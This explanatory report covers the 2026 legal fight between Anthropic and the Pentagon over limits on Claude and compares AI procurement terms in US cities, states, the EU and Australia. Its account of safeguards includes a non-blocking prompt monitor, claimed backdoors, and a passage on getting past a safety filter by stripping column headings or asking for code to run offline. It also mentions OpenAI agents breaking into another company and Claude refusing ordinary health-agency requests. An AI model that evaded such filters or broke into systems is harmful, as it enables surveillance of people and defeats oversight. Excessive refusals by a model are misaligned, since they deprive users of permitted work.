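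In her order, Judge Rita Lin found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

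Anthropic also had no way to change or shut down a model it had delivered. To update Claude Gov, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested before the Pentagon approved it. If an office had used Claude to track millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it. Anthropic kept technical influence only through training, since it could train a model to refuse some requests before delivering it. That influence later became central to the Pentagon's case.

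For two years, these terms caused no recorded concern. While they were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. The Pentagon recorded no supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026.

### The ultimatum

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

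Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, and that a mistake could be grave. It objected to surveillance because it thought AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that "existing law was not written to address". Better models could eventually remove the concern about reliability, but they would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

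On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The demand on Anthropic now applied to all its competitors. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

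Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by then, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous to the military and the second implies that it is essential.

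Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it requested. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The sanctions

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have made Amazon choose between selling cloud services to the Pentagon and selling Claude to anyone.

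A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which allows the government to exclude it from contracts. On March 3, Hegseth designated Anthropic under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

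Within days of Trump's order, many agencies cut off Claude or suspended access, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, although some of their work had nothing to do with defense. A partner of Anthropic switched to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the sanctions meant for them, and the company estimated that the sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

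Negotiations continued after the formal designation. The next day, March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why Anthropic won in California

Each statute sends challenges to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. On March 26, Lin suspended the sanctions challenged in her San Francisco court. According to PBS, the government then removed the "stigmatizing labels" and let its employees and contractors keep using Claude. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on all its claims except the one that Trump had exceeded his own powers.

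Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had attacked its "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael set out the government's entire rationale for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

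The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this argument partly because the government had written in its own filings that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. If Anthropic could do that, accepting the term on February 27 would not have removed the supposed danger.

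She also found little support for the claim that Anthropic was untrustworthy. Michael's memo had warned of "backdoors" and said Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. In court the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do either, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The government had also kept looking for ways to work with Anthropic. In April the White House discussed Mythos, the company's new model, with Amodei, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

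Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier that argues openly over a contract. The statute also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed none, though refusing to buy Claude was an obvious one.

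Lin held that the government had also denied Anthropic due process by acting without giving the company notice or a chance to respond. A hearing might have mattered, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no remote access to its models. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The judge's ruling does not entitle Anthropic to a contract. She wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it may reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another vendor.

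### Why the Pentagon won in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges under § 4713, had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

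On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, relied on a difference between the two statutes. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and does not mention an adversary. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252, but considered them irrelevant to the broader definition in § 4713.

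The majority gave "manipulate" its plain dictionary meaning of arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" its plain meaning of declining to allow something. Anthropic decides through training what Claude will and won't do, so it could fit this definition even with "noble intentions", because the majority considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority also used that reasoning to set aside Anthropic's point that it had no "kill switch". The Pentagon will need new versions of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

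The danger is real, but it also exists with other developers' models and has little to do with the two limits in the contract. A model can refuse a request because of its training even if the supplier has accepted every lawful use, and a usage policy can't stop a model that is already running. The Pentagon could test each version before using it, which should catch common refusals but may miss behavior that appears only in rare conditions.

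The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not from that advocacy. The majority also held that the need for speed justified hearing Anthropic after the exclusion rather than before it. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and refused on June 3 to reverse its decision. The majority reasoned that, by then, the lack of earlier notice had done no harm.

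The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, which, as Anthropic had pointed out, weakened the claim of urgency.

### Where the courts disagree

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Result | Designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban unlawful | Exclusion lawful |
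| Is bad motive required? | Yes, the law concerns adversaries and hidden attacks | No, control over the model's function is enough |
| Trust | No specific reason to expect sabotage | Ample support for a risk in future versions |
| Less intrusive steps | No evidence that the Pentagon considered any | A clean break was reasonable |
| Process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A later chance to respond was enough |
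| Speech | Government retaliated for public criticism | Government acted on a refused contract term |

The different definitions explain why one designation could fail and the other survive, but not why the courts disagreed about speech and process. On speech, the order of events gives each side some support. Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused, which fits the D.C. Circuit's view. But the threat followed weeks of press coverage, and the government attacked Anthropic's ideology in its statements when it imposed the sanctions.

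The sanctions under review also differed in scope. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The refusal of a contract term can plausibly explain that exclusion. Lin also had to consider a ban on Claude at civilian agencies and a boycott by private companies. Retaliation is a more convincing explanation for those measures, because a disagreement over military uses doesn't explain why the Food and Drug Administration's contractor should give up Claude.

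An essay in Just Security similarly argues that courts should defer to the Pentagon if it concludes that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but not if it uses a security label to punish advocacy.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" in § 4713 must mean something similar to the verbs before it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She therefore took it to mean an intentionally subversive act carried out by deception. On this reading, the law does not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

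She also warned that the majority's definition makes a supplier a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Whoever replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" and "deny" could apply to all of them.

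The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign cyber espionage into a possible means of coercing suppliers. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) contrasts the majority's use of a dictionary with what Congress said about the threats it had in mind.

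On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility. It also argues that the secretary skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20.

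The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Bot Mutiny notes that Wired expected years of appeals over both decisions. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the systems its contractors supply, but civilian agencies can buy it.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

xAI reportedly accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February 2026, before Anthropic's deadline. Hegseth had this kind of supplier in mind when he told Amodei that other companies had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

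OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the sanctions and soon published parts of the contract. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but names existing rules that the Pentagon must follow, including the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction is narrower than Anthropic's ban because the directive does not forbid autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force and reviews before the military builds or fields them.

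Critics pointed out that a promise to obey surveillance law adds little to the law itself. In early March OpenAI announced stronger wording that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through the use of personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its models under this contract without a further agreement.

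OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It planned to run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his judgment warrants some skepticism. But it is fair to ask how much a filter can achieve if the contract permits every lawful use.

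Google reportedly reached a classified agreement in April that also allows use for any lawful government purpose. According to press accounts, it includes a statement that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If these accounts are accurate, Google kept much of the language Anthropic wanted but gave up the power to enforce it.

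These deals limit the Pentagon by forbidding a named use, requiring compliance with existing law, or leaving the supplier in control of technology that blocks some requests.

### One search under three kinds of limit

Suppose a military office buys location records for ten million phones in the United States from a data broker. An analyst asks an AI model to find every phone that was at a foreign consulate in the past year, and the address where each one is located most nights. The stated purpose is to look for foreign agents, but most of the phones belong to Americans who have done nothing wrong.

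The search may well be legal. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether the government may buy similar records on the open market. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it had bought such data and did not believe it needed a warrant.

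| Kind of limit | Is the search allowed? | Who decides first? | How might the supplier find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named prohibition | No, if it counts as mass surveillance | The Pentagon, subject to challenge by the supplier | From a contractor, an employee or the press |
| Existing law | Probably | The Pentagon's lawyers | In the same way, but with little ground for complaint |
| Technical control | Only if the controls let it through | The supplier's software | From a flagged request, if it can see the flag |

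Anthropic's named prohibition is the strongest in substance because it can forbid a search that the law allows. A search of ten million phones would count as "mass" surveillance on any ordinary reading, but it is less clear whether a search of 500 would. OpenAI's later wording explicitly covers purchased data, but the Pentagon could still claim that it was looking for foreign agents and not intentionally monitoring Americans.

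A clause that only requires compliance with existing law would probably allow the search unless a court or Congress changed the rules. Its main value is to give the supplier a contractual remedy if the Pentagon breaks the law. OpenAI has said its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if they are later relaxed. This would preserve restrictions that the government later repealed, but it would not prohibit anything that was already legal at signing.

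A filter could stop the search before anyone's address appears. But an analyst could remove the column headings and give the model only numbers and coordinates, or ask it for a program to run on another computer, so that the location data never passes through the filter. A filter strict enough to catch these requests would also block some harmless ones, such as a search for a missing soldier's phone.

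The Pentagon already had an example of unwanted refusals from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. Even so, a refusal that inconveniences a health agency could be far more serious in a military operation.

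An explicit prohibition combined with a way to detect breaches would protect Americans better than either alone. But a private company would also learn more about classified work, which is a large part of the Pentagon's objection. An independent inspector inside the government could check the records instead, but the supplier would then have to trust the inspector's findings.

### Does a limit on use give the supplier a veto?

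Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Rhetoric aside, the argument has some force, because voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses the military. A commander also needs to know in advance what a system will do, and can't pause an operation to debate the meaning of "mass surveillance". Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, stresses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

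Two incidents gave the Pentagon more specific reasons for concern. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a military planner could reasonably hear it as a demand for permission. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports connected this to Palantir, a defense software company, and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the record contains no evidence that the company tried to stop it.

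Anthropic's power was still too limited to be called a "veto". Someone with a veto can stop a decision, but Anthropic could neither see a forbidden use nor switch Claude off. If it learned of a breach, it could complain, sue or refuse to supply the next version. Refusing could hurt a military that had come to depend on Claude, but the Pentagon could reduce that dependence by buying from several developers, as it was already doing.

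The same facts weaken Anthropic's case for the limits. A clause that Anthropic couldn't enforce posed little danger to a military operation, but it also gave Americans little protection from surveillance. It would have worked mainly through people inside the government, such as a Pentagon lawyer who read the contract and told an office not to run a search. That could still matter, because most officials try to follow the contracts their agency signs, but it would do little to stop a secretary determined to ignore the clause.

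Suppliers often warn customers about what a product can't safely do, and Anthropic's limit on weapons was partly such a warning. The Pentagon might reasonably reply that it can test Claude for itself and decide when the model is good enough. The surveillance limit is harder to defend as a safety warning, because Anthropic was also objecting to a gap in the law. Congress is better placed to close that gap, since a statute would bind every supplier and agency. Until Congress acts, a contract may be the only rule available, and the Pentagon can avoid it by choosing a more permissive supplier.

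A person can believe that the Pentagon was right to reject Anthropic's limits but wrong to call the company a security risk. Lawfare has published the argument that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". It can decline to renew a contract or end one for its own convenience. The Pentagon replied in court that these ordinary powers would not cover Anthropic's work as a subcontractor. Lin noted that purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has excluded, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo.

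### What changed for other developers

The January 9 order probably did more than the sanctions to spread "any lawful use" terms. It applies to every company that wants to sell AI to the Pentagon, and xAI reportedly accepted the standard before the government had punished anyone. OpenAI and Google signed later, but both also wanted classified work, so it is unclear how much fear of a similar designation influenced them. GSA also tried to extend the requirement to civilian purchases in its March draft.

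Trade associations told Lin that the sanctions had led to cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships. Some of their members had to redesign products for the government because they had built them with Claude. The associations feared that other companies could face similar treatment without any findings or hearing. After seeing this, a software company may prefer a model whose developer is unlikely to argue with the Pentagon, even if Claude suits the work better.

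The dispute also created pressure for limits on use. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause within days of publishing it. The Pentagon accepted the stronger wording from OpenAI shortly after sanctioning Anthropic over similar limits. It may have agreed more readily because OpenAI had first accepted all lawful uses and framed its restrictions as consistent with existing law.

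## How do states, cities and other countries buy AI?

A mid-sized city can't offer an AI developer a $200 million agreement, as the Pentagon did. Many US state and local governments have instead begun to share questions and contract clauses. The European Commission and the Australian government have published model clauses for public buyers. Most of these documents are templates, which bind a supplier only if an official puts them into a contract. Much of the AI that city employees use comes without a negotiated contract.

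### How AI gets past the purchasing office

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and compared their accounts with the cities' handbooks and contract templates. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. For a large purchase, a city typically publishes a request for proposals, scores the bids, chooses a supplier and negotiates a contract. During this process it can ask about bias testing or forbid the supplier to train on residents' data.

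Cities skip these steps for many AI tools because the tools are cheap or free. Employees can buy things below a set price with a government payment card, on the assumption that expensive projects are the risky ones, but cheap AI tools are often risky too. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and an IT director in another recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that lacked a proper way to get consent for data collection and could have exposed residents' information. Without a negotiation, the city accepts the supplier's terms. An employee who opens a free chatbot account will probably come under the consumer terms, which often let the supplier train on chats unless the user opts out.

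Gifts can also avoid review. Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans as a "philanthropic gift". Other cities "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government has negotiated. For example, Santa Ana's *Knowledge Assistant Licensing Agreement* (2026) with the supplier Madison AI has an appendix that lets other public bodies use the same contract. A city that piggybacks saves months of work but often adds no terms of its own. Suppliers also add AI features to software that cities already use, and employees in several cities struggled to switch these features off.

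Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities through these routes. Interviews in seven cities can't show what the share is nationally, and the sample leaned towards large cities that the researchers reached through personal contacts. The problem may well be worse in small towns, which have fewer staff to notice a new tool.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that can cover free tools as well as purchases. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) makes such a review compulsory. Staff must assess the risk of any AI system before using it, and the finance department must ask bidders to disclose their use of AI. A supplier that violates the policy while running a system for the city may face a claim for breach of contract.

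A review works only if the reviewers have the authority to refuse a purchase. In one city with a compulsory review, an official turned down a purchase because the supplier called basic performance figures "proprietary". In other cities the reviewers could object but not refuse, and purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

### The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet and vendor agreement

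San José's privacy staff found that suppliers hesitated to answer questions about privacy and data use, and colleagues in other governments had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to work on the problem together, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that by April 2026 the resulting GovAI Coalition had more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies, including some in Canada, the United Kingdom and Spain.

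The GovAI Coalition's best-known document, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, is a questionnaire for suppliers. It asks, for example, "What data was used to test system performance?" It also asks how the system performs, when it makes mistakes, and whether anyone has independently studied its accuracy or bias.

The coalition's vendor agreement, an addendum that a city can attach to a purchase contract, turns some of these questions into duties. Its ten provisions cover matters such as performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and audits. According to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), the supplier must also submit a fact sheet and "maintain an updated version". Both documents are templates, and most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. A supplier may therefore face different demands from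 two members of the coalition.

### What suppliers write on the fact sheet

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored each on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology. The suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

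Of the 39 fact sheets, 21 included no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is hard to interpret without knowing the test questions. No supplier reported results on a public dataset, so a city could not use the sheets to compare two products fairly.

The researchers also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Several suppliers saw the sheet as a chance to advertise, since the coalition publishes many of these sheets. Some feared that competitors would read their disclosures, either in the coalition's registry or through a public records request. Others built their products on another company's model and did not have the information. For example, a start-up whose permit chatbot uses an OpenAI model can't describe training data that OpenAI hasn't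 shared.

These findings may make the market look better than it is, because they leave out companies that refused to complete a fact sheet. But the scores cover only written answers, and some suppliers may tell a serious buyer more in private. Kuehnert and colleagues, who partnered with the coalition, recommend using the sheet to start a conversation and relying on audits or trials to judge quality.

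Vague answers are also hard to enforce. One supplier promised "high accuracy" and could argue that a system scoring 80% meets that promise. If it had promised 95% accuracy on a named test, and the contract incorporated the fact sheet, a score of 80% could put it in breach.

### California's terms and the 2026 order

California has written generative AI terms into state contracts. One contract, held in the City of Santa Ana's records, requires the contractor to complete a GenAI fact sheet if an agency asks. The contractor must also notify the state in writing if its service comes to include "previously unreported GenAI technology", even if a subcontractor supplies it. The notice requirement covers AI added to software the state has already bought.

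Under the California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025), prompts that the state provides and the answers to them count as "State Data". A caseworker's question about a family therefore gets the same contractual protection as the state's other records. The California Department of General Services' copy of the *GenAI Special Provisions* requires contractors to "track and disclose the quality of the GenAI Training Data". The state also has a general right to examine and audit. But a contractor that resells someone else's model may find it as hard to track and disclose data quality as to answer the coalition's questions.

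Governor Gavin Newsom ordered further changes on March 30, 2026, four days after Judge Lin suspended the federal sanctions on Anthropic. Executive Order N-5-26 tells state agencies to plan a process that would vet AI companies partly on how they "attest and explain" their safeguards. *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) lists three areas for these safeguards: illegal content, biased models, and violations of civil rights and free speech.

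The order would also let California approve suppliers independently of the federal government, so it could probably keep buying from a company that Washington had excluded. A developer that sells to both governments might have to show federal officials that its model avoids "unsolicited ideological content" and show California that it has safeguards against bias. One model could satisfy both requirements, but federal and state officials may judge the same answer differently.

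The Office of the Governor of California (2026) also asked for recommendations on suspending contractors that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Requiring a court finding would give suppliers more protection than Anthropic had when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

The order's immediate effect was limited. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to reconsider existing contracts. It will affect suppliers through the rules that agencies write under it. Most of that work was due by July 28, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*.

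### Model clauses in Europe and Australia

In March 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated its model clauses for AI contracts. One version covers "high-risk" systems under the EU's AI Act, such as software that helps decide who receives benefits, and a lighter version covers other systems. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is a working document, not an official position, and agencies use it at their own risk.

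The European Commission's earlier *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) already required that "a risk management system shall be established and implemented" before the supplier delivers a high-risk system. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells found that the update changed little, mostly tightening cross-references to the AI Act. He also criticised the accompanying commentary for giving buyers little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract.

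The light version of the European Commission's model clauses, written for AI systems that are not high-risk, may add more protection than the high-risk version, because the AI Act requires much less of those systems. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* lists technical documentation, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity among the subjects the clauses cover. A town that buys a chatbot for its library could use the clauses to get records that the supplier might not otherwise have to keep.

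Australia's model clauses focus more on results. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* describes clauses that require the seller to ensure that the system does not discriminate on grounds that Australian law protects, and does not "pose a reputational risk or undermine public confidence in the government". Reputational risk is much harder for a seller to test for than discrimination, because it may depend on how a minister uses the system. The clauses also require sellers to follow new laws that take effect during the contract, so the seller bears much of the risk of legal change.

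| | Status | Testing and documentation | Audits and incidents | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition | Template | Test results, bias studies and a current fact sheet | Audits and a duty to respond to AI incidents | Questions about training data and whether staff corrections feed back into the system |
| California | Terms in state contracts | Fact sheet on request; training data quality | General audit right; notice of newly added GenAI | State prompts and the resulting answers are state data |
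| EU | Template | Risk management before delivery; technical documentation | Logs, records and monitoring | Separate categories for the buyer's and supplier's datasets |
| Australia | Template | No unlawful discrimination | Action on data breaches | Compliance with the Privacy Act |

These contracts need to define "incident." If a chatbot gives 5,000 residents the wrong deadline for a tax rebate, no personal data has leaked, so a duty to act on data breaches would not cover the error. The GovAI Coalition's incident plan treats routinely inaccurate output as an AI incident. A city that wants prompt notice of such errors should include that definition in its contract.

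### What signed contracts contain

Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions. Transparency terms, such as audit rights, made up 5.3%, cybersecurity terms 3.0%, and fairness and accountability terms 2.4%. There were about 90 fairness and accountability provisions, fewer than one for every two contracts.

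Percentages of provisions are a rough measure, since one strong audit right can matter more than 20 routine clauses. Kim and Kesari also count indemnities as boilerplate, though an indemnity may be the most valuable promise in a contract. Buyers would learn more from the share of contracts with at least one usable testing or audit clause. Even so, the 90 fairness provisions can have appeared in at most 90 of the 215 contracts.

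Michigan shows what can happen without such clauses. In 2013 the state hired a company to build MiDAS, a system to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Over two years MiDAS wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, and Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93%. They found no meaningful terms on bias testing or independent audits in the original contract or in the $78 million contract for its replacement. A testing clause would have helped only if officials had acted on the results, but checking a few hundred cases by hand would probably have exposed a failure that large.

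The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US nonprofit, collected 621 state AI contracts, which ran for seven years on average, so weak terms can last a long time. States had made more than four in five of these contracts through NASPO ValuePoint, a programme in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. If the first state forgets to ask for an audit right, dozens of other governments may go without one.

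### Weak bargaining power and missing expertise

Even when cities ask for better terms, suppliers often refuse. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that suppliers would not say whether they trained on city data or how accurate their systems were for different groups of people. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier found that its contract covered only five support calls. Another stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but payroll software is harder for a city to drop.

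Some officials did not know what to ask. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier the risk that the chatbot would give wrong answers. Others got answers they couldn't use. A privacy specialist whose department asked for a statistical measure of accuracy wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" In another city, staff had to devise their own measures for a gunshot detection system because the supplier provided neither results nor advice on testing it.

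In *Buying AI* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, reviewed the laws and guidance relevant to British councils buying AI and found that together they did not clearly explain how to do so in the public interest.

### Does buying together change suppliers' terms?

Pooled purchasing should give small buyers more power, since a supplier may respond to 900 agencies even if it would ignore a single town. The GovAI Coalition (2025) reported that its members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts by August 2025, but this count doesn't show whether any supplier improved its standard terms in response. The best-documented effect is on disclosure. Suppliers must complete a fact sheet to join the coalition, and dozens have done so, though their answers often lack detail.

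The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands on vendors can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A small city may then lose a useful product, and its employees may turn to free tools with no negotiated protection.

The coalition's funding could also affect how hard it presses suppliers. It is becoming an independent nonprofit and plans to raise some of its money from private-sector sponsors, which may include companies that sell to its members. Its procurement committee excludes suppliers, and that rule will matter more if suppliers help pay for the coalition's events.

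Members could also share the cost of testing. An independent evaluator could run every permit chatbot on the same few hundred questions and publish the results, which would cost each of 900 agencies very little. Cities would no longer have to rely on a supplier's claims about how well its product works, even if the supplier still refused to disclose its training data.

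## How do contracts compare with statutes?

A statute binds every company within its scope, while a contract binds only its parties. A public authority can enforce a statute on behalf of people who never signed anything, but parties can agree on a contract in days and fit it to a single product. Both applied in 2026 when Grok users made sexual images of real people and when OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Contracts did little in either case, and the new AI statutes did little more at first. Public authorities relied mostly on older, more general laws.

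### AI laws in Europe, California and New York

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document each model, give information to the authorities or to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. These duties began in 2025. But the Commission could not investigate or fine developers until August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

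California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

| | Anthropic's standard commercial terms | AI Act, general-purpose models | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
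|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anthropic and its customer | Developers that offer such models in the EU | Developers of the most powerful models, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same group |
| Who can enforce | Either party | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
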